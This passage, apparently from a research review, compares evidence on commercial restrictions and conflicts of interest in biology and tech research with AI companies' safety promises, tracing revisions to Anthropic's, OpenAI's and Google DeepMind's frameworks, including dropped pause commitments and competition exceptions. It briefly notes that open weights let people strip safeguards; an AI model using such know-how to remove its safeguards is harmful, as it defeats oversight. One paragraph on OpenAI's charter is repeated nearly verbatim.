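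Williams concludes that society would have gained if someone had paid Celera for its work and released the data at once. She does not claim that the world would have been better off without Celera. Many observers think competition from the company sped up the public project, in which case Celera may have advanced research on most genes while holding it back on a few.

### Why the results differ

| Study | Restriction | What changed | Effect on later research |
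|---|---|---|---|
| Murray and Stern | Patents on published discoveries | The patent office granted the patent | 9–17% fewer citations |
| Sampat and Williams | Patents on human genes | The patent office granted or refused the patent | None on average |
| Murray and colleagues | DuPont's licences for mice | The NIH negotiated easier terms | 20–40% more citations |
| Williams | Celera's contracts for gene data | The public project sequenced the same genes | 20–30% less research and fewer tests under Celera's control |

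The effects are smaller for patents than for contracts and licences. Because patented knowledge is public, a biologist can read a patented gene's sequence in a databank and start work without asking anybody. A biologist who needs an engineered mouse has to get it from a person or supplier, who can require a signed agreement first. Celera's customers likewise had to deal with the company before they could use its data commercially.

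To enforce a patent, its owner first has to find out that a university laboratory is using the invention and then decide whether a lawsuit is worth the cost and the bad publicity, so many academics can ignore patents with little risk. The 2013 survey found that some biologists also ignore the contracts universities require for sharing materials. DuPont's terms were harder to evade, and scientists hardly ever broke them by sharing Cre-lox mice, according to AcaWiki's summary.

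The two patent studies still disagree, most likely because they measure different things. If a patent leads scientists to study the same gene with another method, citations to the paper linked to the patent fall while research on the gene continues. The patents also differed, since those linked to papers in *Nature Biotechnology* covered many kinds of techniques and products. The explanation based on access and enforcement is plausible but unproven, because there are only four studies and they differ in many other ways.

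If it is right, AI resembles the cases in which restrictions did more harm. Frontier AI companies control access directly, because their best models run on their own computers. This control is stronger than Celera's in that outsiders could see Celera's sequences. But it is weaker in that an AI researcher shut out of one company's model can often study another, while a scientist interested in one gene can't use a different gene.

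### Do companies withhold more when a finding becomes valuable?

None of the four studies shows whether people hid their own results because they hoped to profit. Moon (2011), which Williams summarizes in a footnote, comes closer. When scientists first link a gene to a disease or another trait, the gene becomes more commercially interesting because a company may be able to base a test or a drug on it. Moon found that after such a discovery, research organizations outside universities became less likely to publish on the gene, relative to universities.

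This is what we would expect from Dasgupta and David's account. The same organizations changed their behaviour when the value of secrecy rose, so the result does not depend on comparing secretive people with open ones. But the change is measured relative to universities, and some of it may come from universities publishing more, since a newly discovered link to a disease also attracts academics. An organization that withholds a useful finding also would not necessarily withhold a dangerous one.

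### Possible natural experiments in AI

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have estimated how a change in access to an AI model or dataset affected outside research on its safety. Several events might make such a study possible.

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. Anyone could download the weights and read the reasoning in full, while OpenAI showed users only a summary of the reasoning from its comparable model, o1. A study could count papers on whether such reasoning accurately reflects how a model reaches its answer, before and after the release, and compare the change with that for safety topics R1 didn't affect. But R1 was also cheap and new, so researchers might have rushed to study it even if DeepSeek had kept the weights private.

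A withdrawal of access would be a cleaner test, because the model stays the same. In March 2023 OpenAI gave users three days' notice that it would withdraw Codex, a programming model on which many published experiments relied. Researchers protested and the company kept the model available to them, so the case can't be used to measure the effect of losing access. Social media offers a closer parallel to Celera's data. Twitter ended free access to its data in 2023, and a study could compare later research on its recommendation algorithms with research on platforms that did not change their terms.

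Any such study should measure harm as well as count publications, which would capture only the benefit. Easier access to a cancer-prone mouse endangered nobody outside the laboratory, so Murray and colleagues could treat additional research as a benefit. Open weights help people who look for flaws in a model, but they also help people who want to remove its safeguards, and a developer cannot recall weights that people have downloaded.

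### Untested links between profit and weaker safety

The argument that commercialization weakens safety has several steps, and the evidence mainly covers one of them. Studies have shown that biologists do less with restricted results, at least when the owner controls access. Moon's study offers some support for an earlier step, that the expectation of profit leads researchers to withhold results.

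Nobody has tested whether people discover fewer hazards when there is less outside research. The studies of mice and genes count all follow-on papers alike, whether they build on a result, repeat it or refute it. A study could instead count only failed replications, corrections and reports of harm. Restricting access would do less damage to safety than total paper counts suggest if outsiders rarely check one another's work even with full access, and more if checking is the first thing researchers give up when access becomes difficult.

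The claim that competition weakens precautions rests on the race model and on anecdotes. Testing it would require a measure of precautions, such as the number of days a company spends testing each model before release, and events that suddenly intensified competition, perhaps a rival's unexpected launch. This is hard to do because companies have mostly kept records of their precautions private, as the theory predicts.

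The effect of the profit motive is the hardest to isolate. In biology, the Bayh-Dole Act gave all American universities a stake in patents at once, which left no obvious comparison group. The act also took effect while the NIH was relaxing its safety rules for other reasons. In AI, the companies with the most to gain also have the most capable models, the most computing power and the most attention from governments, so a difference in their conduct could come from any of these.

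## Conflicts of interest: comparing funded with independent research

The studies of patents, mice and genes estimated how much research people did under commercial restrictions, not whether financial interests make published research less reliable. A researcher has a conflict of interest when a financial stake could bias their professional judgement, whether or not it does. Counting these stakes shows how many researchers face a possible bias, but detecting the bias requires comparing what funded and independent researchers conclude about similar questions. Medicine has many such comparisons, but studies of AI and other computing research have mostly counted financial ties.

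### How money can bias research without fraud

A company can publish its favourable results and withhold the others. *How Basic Scientists Help the Pharmaceutical Industry Market Drugs* cites an analysis of 546 drug trials in a public register. Researchers published 32% of the trials funded entirely by companies within two years of the trials' completion, compared with 54% of those funded by governments. A lower publication rate misleads readers if companies withhold unfavourable results more often than favourable ones, which they have an obvious reason to do.

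Researchers can also design a study to favour one answer by choosing what to measure, how long to follow people, and how strong the evidence must be before they report an effect. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* gives an example from Meta. In a study of Facebook's benefits for well-being, Meta's researchers accepted any result that chance alone would produce less than 10% of the time. A later project by Meta and academics on the 2020 American election used a stricter standard. It found a 2.6% fall in votes for Donald Trump among people who stopped using the platform, but did not count the fall as significant, although it would have been significant under the well-being study's standard. The stricter standard is defensible, because the election project tested many outcomes and some would have looked significant by luck. But a company that applies it only to possible harms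 will find fewer harms than benefits.

Selective funding is harder to notice. The company leaves researchers free to work as they like and simply chooses which ones to pay.

### A model of selective funding

Holman and Bruner (2017), in *Experimentation by Industrial Selection*, begin with a medical disaster. Cardiologists in the 1970s believed that irregular heartbeats set off most heart attacks, and some hoped that drugs to steady the heartbeat would save lives. They disagreed about how to test the drugs. Bernard Lown's group at Harvard wanted to count deaths, which took years, while Morganroth and Winkle measured the heartbeat, which took days or weeks.

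Drug companies funded researchers who tested heart-rhythm drugs by measuring their effect on the heartbeat. Morganroth recommended much the same methods before and after he took company money. When Winkle noticed a potential for deadly side effects and began more rigorous tests, the companies cancelled his contracts. Researchers who kept their funding published prolifically, wrote textbooks and sat on FDA panels, and even researchers without company money adopted their method. In 1989 a large trial that counted deaths showed that the drugs were killing patients. By one estimate, they had killed tens of thousands of people, and perhaps hundreds of thousands.

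Holman and Bruner argue that this could have happened even if every scientist was honest. Their model works as follows:

1. Twenty scientists compare a drug with no treatment. The drug succeeds 45% of the time and no treatment 50% of the time, but the scientists don't know this.
2. In each round, every scientist tests whichever option he or she thinks is better, in 50 to 100 trials. The scientists then revise their beliefs in the light of their own results and their contacts' results.
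3. Their methods differ, so the drug looks better than it is to some scientists and worse to others.
4. A company pays for extra trials by any scientist whose method overstates the drug's success by more than a set margin.
5. From time to time a scientist leaves, and a newcomer learns the method of one of the others. The chance of learning from a particular scientist equals that scientist's share of all the trials.

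In simulations, company funding made scientists less likely to settle on the better option, and more funding reduced the likelihood further. The effect disappeared when all the scientists used the same method, because the company could no longer choose whom to fund based on their method.

A simplified example shows how company funding spreads a method, and why public money may not help. Suppose four of the twenty scientists use a method that makes the drug look better than it is. In both this group and the other sixteen, half run 60 trials a round and half run 80. The company pays each of the four to run 20 more trials. A public agency then pays for another 20 by anyone now running more than 75.

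| Who pays for extra trials | Trials using the flattering method | Chance that a newcomer learns it |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 280 of 1,400 | 20.0% |
| The company | 360 of 1,480 | 24.3% |
| The company, and an agency that rewards total output | 440 of 1,720 | 25.6% |
| The company, and an agency that ignores company-funded trials | 400 of 1,680 | 23.8% |

The agency that rewards total output increases the bias, because the company's money has raised two of the less productive scientists above the agency's threshold. The differences are small, but they accumulate because each newcomer may later teach others. In Holman and Bruner's simulations, rewarding total output also increased the bias, and ignoring company-funded work reduced it.

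The model shows that selective funding can bias a field, but not how often it does. It assumes that a company can tell in advance whose methods will suit it. If the model is right, a study that follows scientists before and after they take company money, which is a common test of bias, would miss this effect because none of the scientists would have changed their minds.

### Funded and independent drug studies

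The best evidence of bias comes from *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review by Cochrane, an organization that evaluates medical research. It drew on 75 papers comparing company-sponsored studies of drugs or medical devices with other studies. Sponsored studies were 27% more likely to find that the product worked and 34% more likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. If 50 of every 100 independent studies found that a product worked, about 64 of every 100 sponsored studies would too.

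Companies may test products that are more likely to succeed, which would explain some of the gap without any bias. But sponsored studies were also 17% less likely to reach conclusions that agreed with their own results, and better products can't explain that. The sponsored studies did as well as the others on standard quality checks, such as how researchers assigned patients to treatments, and did better at keeping patients and doctors unaware of who received which treatment. Cochrane therefore attributes the gap to biases that the standard checks don't detect. On harms, which matter most for safety norms, only four papers had usable comparisons, too few to show whether sponsorship made a difference.

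A smaller comparison does concern a hazard, the possibility that erythropoietin helps tumours grow. This hormone, which increases red blood cells, was one of the first very profitable drugs made with recombinant DNA, and many anaemic cancer patients took it. According to *How Basic Scientists Help the Pharmaceutical Industry Market Drugs*, 32 of 34 independent studies found that it triggered signals in cells that might promote cancer. None of the ten researchers funded or employed by its manufacturers reported such signals. So large a gap is very unlikely to be due to chance. The company-funded researchers may have chosen different cells or doses, left out unwelcome results, or won their funding because their methods seldom showed the effect. The comparison can't distinguish these explanations, and in 2013 it was still unclear whether the drug speeds up tumour growth in patients.

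### Synthroid and Jesse Gelsinger

The manufacturer of Synthroid, a widely used thyroid drug, paid for a study in which Betty Dong of UCSF compared it with cheaper versions and found that they worked as well. Boots Pharmaceuticals, which had since acquired the drug, tried to stop her from publishing, as Kneller, Mongeon and colleagues (2014) recount in *Industry-University Collaborations in Canada, Japan, the UK and USA*. Dong's contract required the company's written consent to publish. In 1995 she withdrew her paper shortly before a leading medical journal was due to print it, and it did not appear until 1997. The case is direct evidence that a company suppressed a result, though the result threatened its sales rather than revealing a danger to patients.

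Jesse Gelsinger's case involved danger, but the influence of money is less clear. Gelsinger, who was 18 and had a mild form of a liver disorder, died in September 1999, four days after researchers at the University of Pennsylvania gave him an experimental gene therapy. James Wilson, who led the programme, had founded Genovo, a company that helped fund his institute and had rights to its discoveries. Wilson and the university both owned shares in Genovo. The university's conflict-of-interest committee had reviewed the arrangement and allowed it with conditions.

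The FDA found that the team had not properly reported serious side effects in earlier participants. The team had also treated Gelsinger although his last blood test was outside the trial's limits. Wilson's shares gave him a reason to want the trial to continue, but nobody has shown that the shares caused these failures to report hazards and contain risky work. Researchers who wanted only to be first with a cure might have made the same mistakes.

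### American disclosure rules and their effects

Before most journals required it, biologists seldom disclosed their financial interests. *Scientific journals and their authors' financial interests* (1998), a pilot study by Krimsky and colleagues, examined 789 articles that university scientists in Massachusetts published in 1992 in 14 leading journals. It counted a first or last author as having an interest if he or she had applied for a closely related patent, sat on a biotechnology company's scientific advisory board, or was an officer, director or major shareholder of a company in a related business. 34% of the articles had at least one such author, and almost none of the articles disclosed the interest. Most of these authors broke no rule, since only two of the 14 journals then required disclosure, according to Scientific American's *The Ties That Bind*.

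The 34% figure measures only how many articles were exposed to a conflict of interest, because the team did not check whether these articles reached different conclusions from the rest. The national figure was probably lower, since Massachusetts had unusually many biotechnology companies. But the count also left out consulting fees and small shareholdings, which could have raised it.

From October 1995, the Public Health Service (which includes the NIH) and the National Science Foundation, two of the main federal funders of research, required grant applicants to disclose relevant financial interests to their universities, which had to review them and manage any conflict. The threshold was $10,000, or 5% ownership of a company. In 2011 the Public Health Service lowered its threshold to $5,000 and counted any stake in a privately held company. It also made universities, instead of scientists,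 decide which interests were relevant. After Gelsinger's death, the American Society of Gene Therapy told members who ran trials not to own shares in the companies sponsoring those trials.

Journals' conflict-of-interest rules at first had little visible effect. Krimsky and Rothenberg (2001) found that about 16% of 1,396 leading journals had a conflict-of-interest policy in 1997. They then read 61,134 articles in 181 of the journals with policies and found disclosures of personal financial interests in only 327 (0.5%). Editors were probably not removing many disclosures, since about three quarters of those who answered a survey said they always or almost always printed them. Krimsky and Rothenberg concluded that most authors with interests were not complying. Comparing the 0.5% with the earlier study's 34% exaggerates the problem, because that study covered a biotechnology centre and counted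 patents. Six journals that made every author choose from a list of standard statements got far more answers, so a direct question seems to work better than a general instruction.

Universities also restricted what sponsors could demand. After a case similar to Dong's, the University of Toronto and its hospitals banned contracts that let a sponsor suppress results. Kneller and colleagues report that most American and Canadian research universities now allow only limited publication delays. In the mid-1990s, between 5% and 6% of life scientists said they had delayed a publication by more than six months to slow the spread of unwelcome results. In 2006, about 2% said so, including 5% of those with industry funding and 1% of the majority without it. The rules may have helped reduce these delays, but scientists may also have become less willing to admit to them.

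Disclosure rules may also affect who works with companies. In *What, Me Worry?*, Holman (2021) cites evidence that academics work with industry less often at universities where these rules are strict. Either the rules discourage them, or those who want company money choose to work elsewhere.

### Undisclosed ties in technology research

*The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020) was an early attempt to trace technology companies' money in AI research. Abdalla and Abdalla found that more than half of the computer scientists whose funding they could trace at four leading North American universities had taken money from large technology companies. All but one of the ethics and fairness workshops they examined at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, from 2015 to 2019 had an organizer who worked or had recently worked for such a company. They compare the companies with tobacco firms, which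 paid for research partly to appear responsible. Lawsuits eventually produced records of the tobacco firms' intentions. No such records exist for the technology companies, and Abdalla and Abdalla do not claim to have proved that the companies intended to influence academics. Their figures predate ChatGPT and are now mainly of historical interest.

*The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman and three colleagues, 2025) looked for undisclosed industry ties. Meta's website listed more than a thousand people who had received its open research awards or fellowships, but only 472 papers by independent academics acknowledged Meta funding. This is a weak test, because it compares a number of people with a number of papers, and some recipients may have published nothing relevant.

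In *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, the same team (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) checked 295 articles about social media in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and four related journals. They looked for authors who had worked for Google, Meta, Microsoft or X, received funding from them, or written papers with their staff within the three to five years that each journal's rules cover. They found such ties for 49% of the articles, but a reader could have identified a tie from only 20% of the 295. Of the 227 articles that declared no competing interests, 42% had a tie.

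Industry ties were also common among the academic editors who judged the articles. Editors with such ties handled about a third of the papers whose academic editor the team could identify, and none of the published papers mentioned the ties. When the team checked public records against editors' CVs, the records included only 14% of the years in which a company had funded an editor.

These figures come from social media research, though three of the four companies also develop AI. Other studies have counted industry's presence in AI research by simpler methods:

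| Study | Papers | What counts as a tie | Share with a tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krimsky's pilot study | 789 biology and medical articles, 1992 | Related patent, advisory seat, or senior role or major stake in a company | 34% |
| Bak-Coleman and colleagues | 295 articles on social media | Recent funding, employment or joint papers | 49% |
| Bosten and Kleinberg (2025), *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* | Papers on language processing, 2000–2024 | An author who works in industry | 28% |
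| Gnewuch and Ruas | AI conference papers, 2022 | Company funding in the acknowledgements | 9% |

The definitions differ so much that the shares are weak evidence of which field has more conflicts. The last two rows count only ties that authors disclosed, so they can't show how many AI researchers conceal one. There appears to be no count of undisclosed ties in AI safety research.

Bak-Coleman and colleagues found that papers with industry ties were more common than expected in research on why people share misinformation, and rare in research on how platforms work. This pattern would suit companies that want to blame users for the problem. But the study can't show whether the companies changed researchers' interests or, as in Holman and Bruner's model, chose researchers who already had them.

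Control over data can bias research more directly than a grant. In the 2020 election project, Meta approved all the experiments. During the study period it also took 63 temporary measures against harmful content, which the researchers did not mention when they published. The results may therefore describe a platform with less harmful content than usual. In an earlier data-sharing programme, academics had written several papers before anyone discovered that the dataset lacked nearly half of the users whose political preferences Meta had identified. There is no sign that Meta left them out on purpose, but outsiders had no other data to check it against.

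### OpenAI and the FrontierMath benchmark

FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems that Epoch AI, a nonprofit research group, uses to test AI models. Epoch announced it in November 2024. The next month, OpenAI reported that its new model o3 had solved just over 25% of the problems, while other models had solved less than 2%, according to Fortune (2025). Epoch did not disclose that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark until around that time. *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, pointed out that a version of Epoch's paper dated 20 December thanked the company.

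Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* later set out the terms. OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems. It could see all the problems and solutions, except the solutions to 50 that Epoch was setting aside for independent tests. Epoch needed permission to name OpenAI publicly. Epoch asked before the November announcement but received permission only shortly before OpenAI presented o3. The contract let Epoch tell the mathematicians who wrote the problems that an AI company was paying, but many did not know. Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, apologized and said Epoch should have negotiated harder.

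Epoch had a conflict of interest that readers could not see, and OpenAI had access to answers that its competitors lacked. OpenAI could have used the problems to prepare o3, but nobody has shown that it did, so these facts do not show that o3's score was too high.

The complaints changed Epoch's behaviour. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* now says that OpenAI funded the benchmark and has exclusive access to part of it. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists further payments from OpenAI in 2026, including one for an audit of FrontierMath's data, and says that Epoch is committed to disclosing industry sponsorship. No law required these disclosures, but Epoch depends on its reputation for independence, which gave its critics some power over it.

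### Shares held by safety researchers

AI companies pay many employees partly in shares. A safety researcher may therefore have to judge whether a model is ready for release while owning shares that a delay could make less valuable. Shares can also encourage caution, since a serious accident might ruin the company. But a delay has an immediate and certain cost, while the accident may never happen.

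The Public Health Service's rules would treat most of these holdings as significant. They count any relevant stake in a private company, and any worth more than $5,000 in a publicly traded one. But the rules apply to institutions that receive the Service's research money, and frontier AI companies have no equivalent rules. Drug companies' scientists own shares too, but the FDA reviews their data before a drug goes on sale, and FDA staff generally may not own shares in drug companies. No American statute requires such a review of AI models, though some AI companies let outside evaluators examine their judgements.

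Public records contain little information about how much equity safety researchers hold in their employers. Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026. American rules require such a filing to list the holdings of directors, top executives and large shareholders, but not of ordinary employees. Anthropic's seven co-founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which reduces what they can gain personally. But the pledge does not remove the conflict, because a founder who wants to support good causes will have more to give if the shares rise.

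No study appears to have tested whether safety researchers who own shares in their employer rate its risks lower than independent researchers do. A study could give both groups the same test results, without the company's name, and compare their ratings. A difference would still be hard to interpret, because people who think the risks are manageable may be more willing to join an AI company.

### Research that exists because companies paid for it

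Company money also pays for much of the safety research that exists. In the count by Strauss and colleagues, five companies produced about a third of the papers on the safety and reliability of generative AI. Epoch says it approached several possible funders before OpenAI paid for FrontierMath. Abdalla and Abdalla want universities to end or severely reduce their ties with industry, but *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* rejects complete separation because companies can give academics data they could not get elsewhere.

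Academic studies disagree about whether industry ties do more good than harm. Holman compared a review of research by economists and business scholars with one of research by philosophers of science. Each review cited more than 100 works, but no work appeared in both. The economists and business scholars mostly found that academics who worked with companies published more, until industry projects took up more than 30 to 40% of their work. The philosophers mostly found that industry ties distorted research.

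Holman thinks the favourable view results partly from what its supporters measure. They count papers and rank journals, but neither can show whether a finding is true. By those measures, the cardiologists who promoted the deadly heart drugs were successful. The same objection applies to the count of safety papers, which shows that companies fund a lot of research, but not that the research is reliable. But philosophers rely heavily on particular episodes, such as the heart drugs, which can't show how often company money does harm.

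Replacing company money with donations would not remove every financial interest. Epoch's largest supporter is Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder that gave it $22.7 million in October 2026. Most of Coefficient Giving's money comes from the fortune of Dustin Moskovitz, who invested in Anthropic. Jaan Tallinn, an investor who has also donated to Epoch, led Anthropic's first large funding round. Epoch also invests some of its funds in AI and semiconductor shares, which it discloses on its website.

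Public agencies have no such investments, but they could still reinforce companies' choices if they reward whoever has published most. Holman and Bruner propose ignoring company-funded work when judging applicants. This would be hard to apply in AI safety, where a researcher's best work may have depended on a company's models or computing power even without a grant from it.

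## AI companies' safety promises compared with their conduct

A financial stake shows only that a company might put profit before safety. Comparing the company's published promises with what it did next is a more direct check. Companies can also rewrite a promise before they have to keep it, so changes between versions matter as much as breaches.

### The Asilomar AI Principles

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks, organized the 2017 meeting at Asilomar and published its 23 principles. Two of them cover problems that companies now face. Under the fifth, teams building AI should cooperate so that nobody cuts corners on safety. Under the twenty-second, there should be strict controls on systems designed for recursive self-improvement, in which each version of an AI helps to build a better one. The signatories included Demis Hassabis of DeepMind and Sutskever,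 then at OpenAI. But the principles didn't specify what a team should do if its rivals refused to cooperate, or who would decide whether its controls were strict enough.

In *Getting democracy wrong*, Blue and Hogan (2024) argue that the principles strengthened industry's control over AI governance. Publicly funded scientists led the 1975 conference, whereas the people and institutions behind the 2017 conference had financial interests in AI. Attendance in 2017 was by invitation, and prominent critics of the industry, such as the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, were absent. Blue and Hogan reason that if developers write the first rules, they also define the problem, and the public and regulators can only react. At a follow-up meeting in 2000 attended by many of the original organizers, participants concluded that the Asilomar model no longer suited even biotechnology, partly because commercial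 interests had undermined scientists' claim to govern themselves.

Blue and Hogan are more convincing about who took part than about what followed. They do not identify a law that the principles delayed or replaced. They also treat worries about far more capable AI as a distraction from present harms, but by 2026 Anthropic was warning investors about such risks in a securities filing. The principles' main weakness was that a company could endorse them without changing its conduct.

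### OpenAI's charter

OpenAI made more specific promises in its *Charter* of April 2018. The most unusual was that if another "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AI that could outperform people at most economically valuable work, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years.

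OpenAI's 2018 charter promises that if a value-aligned, safety-conscious project comes close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI does, OpenAI will stop competing with that project and start assisting it. OpenAI appears never to have acted on this promise, and it alone judges whether a rival shares its values and how close that rival is. Anthropic, which some of OpenAI's former safety researchers founded, could plausibly qualify, but the two companies have become close competitors.

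In July 2023 OpenAI pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to research on controlling AI more capable than people. Fortune, citing unnamed sources, reported in May 2024 that the team responsible, which OpenAI had since disbanded, had never received anything close to that share.

### GPT-2, GPT-4 and two kinds of secrecy

The charter predicted that safety concerns would lead OpenAI to publish less, and within a year they did. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that writes text, and released a paper and a small version. It held back the weights of the largest version because people might use it to mass-produce fake news, reviews and comments. OpenAI released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, and meanwhile let outside research groups study how people might misuse the model.

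*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) describes the objections to withholding GPT-2. Richard Socher, chief scientist at the software company Salesforce, first said that models like GPT-2 were not dangerous. When his own team published one, he said they were dangerous and that this was a reason for openness. Two master's students at Brown University rebuilt GPT-2 and published their version to show that withholding it was futile.

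Critics borrowed many of their arguments from computer security, where researchers usually publish software flaws after warning the manufacturer. Shevlane and Dafoe think this works because a manufacturer can often fix a flaw within weeks and send the fix to everyone over the internet. Nobody can send readers an update that lets them recognize machine-written text. To judge whether publication would do more to help attackers or defenders, Shevlane and Dafoe ask:

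1. Could attackers get the knowledge anyway, by discovering it or from one another?
2. Could they use it? Publication helps most those who are skilled enough to apply a result but not to discover it.
3. Would defenders learn something new, and would more of them work on the problem?
4. Does an effective defence exist, and can people adopt it cheaply?

They reject the excuse that someone else will soon publish the same thing, and say researchers should ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. This test covers only deliberate misuse, so it leaves out the scientific value of letting others check a result.

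By this test, the GPT-2 delay was a reasonable precaution. Many people could have run such a model but not trained one, and defences against machine-written text were poor. The Brown students showed that some outsiders could rebuild the model, but they published their version six months after OpenAI's announcement. OpenAI gained publicity from the delay, but it had no product to protect.

In 2020 OpenAI sold access to GPT-3 on its own computers instead of releasing the weights. It argued that this would pay for research and let it cut off people who misused the model. From then on, it had both safety and commercial reasons to keep the weights private.

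The GPT-4 report of March 2023, which cited both competition and safety, went further:

| | GPT-2 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| What OpenAI withheld | Weights of the larger versions | Weights, model size, design, hardware, computing power, training data and methods |
| Who could have used it | Anyone able to run a model, including spammers | For the training details, mainly organizations able to train a very large model |
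| How long | Nine months | No end date |
| OpenAI's commercial stake | No product | Paid subscriptions and a partnership with Microsoft |

Withholding GPT-4's weights could prevent ordinary misuse. Keeping its training details secret also has a serious safety justification, because the details could help careless developers catch up and make the race more dangerous. But they would help every competitor, careful or not. Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told The Verge in March 2023 that safety was not yet as important a reason for the secrecy as competition. His statement is unusually good evidence of OpenAI's motives because he had strong reason to emphasize safety.

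OpenAI also planned to share further details with outsiders who could advise it on how to balance secrecy and openness. That would have been a good way to separate the two motives, but OpenAI has not published any of this advice. When the Alignment Research Center tested GPT-4, it did not have the final version and could not train the model further to bring out hidden abilities.

### How Anthropic's safety framework changed

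A safety framework is a company's published statement of which model capabilities trigger which precautions. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) logs later changes. The 2023 version defined "AI Safety Levels", each with its own safeguards. As PC Gamer quotes it, the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if a model's abilities advanced faster than the safeguards.

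| Version | Main changes | Anthropic's reasons |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Full tests every six months instead of three; a model's ability to copy itself no longer triggers stricter safeguards automatically; new threshold for AI that speeds up AI research | Frequent tests crowded out thorough ones; the old trigger was too low |
| March 2025 | No more promise to define the next level's tests before reaching the current level | Dangerous abilities do not arrive in neat levels |
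| May 2025 | The stricter security standard no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders | Few employees could steal a model, and the main threats did not depend on theft |
| February 2026 | No more promise to pause regardless of competitors; new public goals and regular risk reports | Unclear tests, weak regulation, and safeguards that one company could not achieve alone |
| April 2026 | Anthropic's trust can demand outside review of risk reports and must approve the reviewers | Formal oversight |
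| July 2026 | New definition of the AI research threshold; complete risk reports go to at least 200 employees instead of all staff with regular clearance | The threshold was hard to define; some information was too sensitive |

Many of these changes have sensible explanations, but the timing of two is awkward. Anthropic narrowed its security standard on 14 May 2025, eight days before first applying it to a model. It dropped the pause promise less than nine months before announcing that it had met one of its most serious thresholds.

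Anthropic (2026) explained the February rewrite by saying that its models had approached some thresholds without clearly crossing them. The models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, for example, but slower laboratory studies gave ambiguous results, and newer models had appeared by the time the studies ended. Anthropic had also hoped that governments would act as the dangers became clearer, but they mostly had not. It added that at the highest levels it might need security against the most capable states, which no company could achieve alone.

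According to the policy, if careful developers paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. Semafor reports that an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The company also cited "heightened competition" in a statement to Business Insider, quoted by Firstpost.

This argument may be right, but Anthropic knew about competition when it made the promise. OpenAI and Google were already ahead of it in 2023, and the original policy allowed loosening the restrictions only in an extreme emergency. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it broke its commitments. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, agrees that the pause commitment is gone but stresses that Anthropic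 did not lower any existing safeguard.

The framework did change Anthropic's conduct while it was in force. To comply with it, the company built filters that block requests for help with chemical and biological weapons, and in May 2025 it put the full set of safeguards in place although it was not certain that its model required them. Anthropic therefore kept its promise when the burden was moderate, but withdrew the part that could have stopped it from training new models.

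### OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's frameworks

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of December 2023 rated models as low, medium, high or critical risk in four areas. OpenAI would release a model only if its risk was medium or lower after safeguards, and would stop developing one whose risk remained critical. In April 2025 OpenAI simplified the ratings. It would release a model with high capability only with sufficient safeguards, and a model with critical capability would need safeguards during development too. OpenAI also removed persuasion from the areas it tracked and said it would deal with political manipulation through its usage rules.

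Google DeepMind, by contrast, added a persuasion threshold in September 2025, for models that could change people's beliefs and behaviour in harmful ways. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* had begun in May 2024 with thresholds for autonomy, biology, cyberattacks and AI research. The company also extended safety reviews to some models that only its own staff used. Competition therefore does not push every threshold in the same direction.

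All three companies, however, added similar exceptions for competition. In October 2024 a footnote in Anthropic's policy allowed weaker safeguards if a rival passed a threshold without equivalent protections. In February 2025 Google said whether it adopted its protocols might depend on whether others did so. Two months later OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. It said it would do this only if it announced the change, confirmed that its own release would not meaningfully add to the danger, and kept its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

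These exceptions fit poorly with the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, which all three companies accepted at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The signatories promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. The commitments made no exception for when a rival acts recklessly, but nobody can enforce them, and each company sets its own thresholds.

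Companies have kept some commitments and been late with others. In July 2025 OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as highly capable in biology and added safeguards, though it lacked definitive proof that the model had reached that level. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March 2025 but did not publish a safety document for it until about three weeks later.

### Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated progress

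Anthropic's policy sets a threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up AI research. A company's models meet it if they could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. They also meet it if Anthropic "observes or expects" progress at twice the normal rate, the doubling plausibly comes largely from AI, and the trend seems likely to speed progress up further.

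Doubling the rate of progress means making two years' progress in one. In the policy's example, computing power and the efficiency of training methods each normally triple in a year, for a combined ninefold gain. Two such years produce an 81-fold gain, so doubling the rate means a gain of 81-fold in one year, not 18-fold.

In an amendment to its share prospectus on 10 November 2026, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected of future models, not on current models. In *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, Nicholas Zinner (2026) compared this version of the filing with two earlier ones. On 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might notice a significant acceleration only after it had happened. On 2 November, it added that this had already occurred and that it might "imminently" meet the threshold. Zinner found no separate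 announcement on the company's news or policy pages.

Anthropic may have been late. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, said it was plausible that the company had crossed the threshold by July.

Under the 2025 policy, a similar finding would have required much stronger security, and Anthropic would have had to pause if it could not provide it. Under the 2026 policy, the finding has three main consequences:

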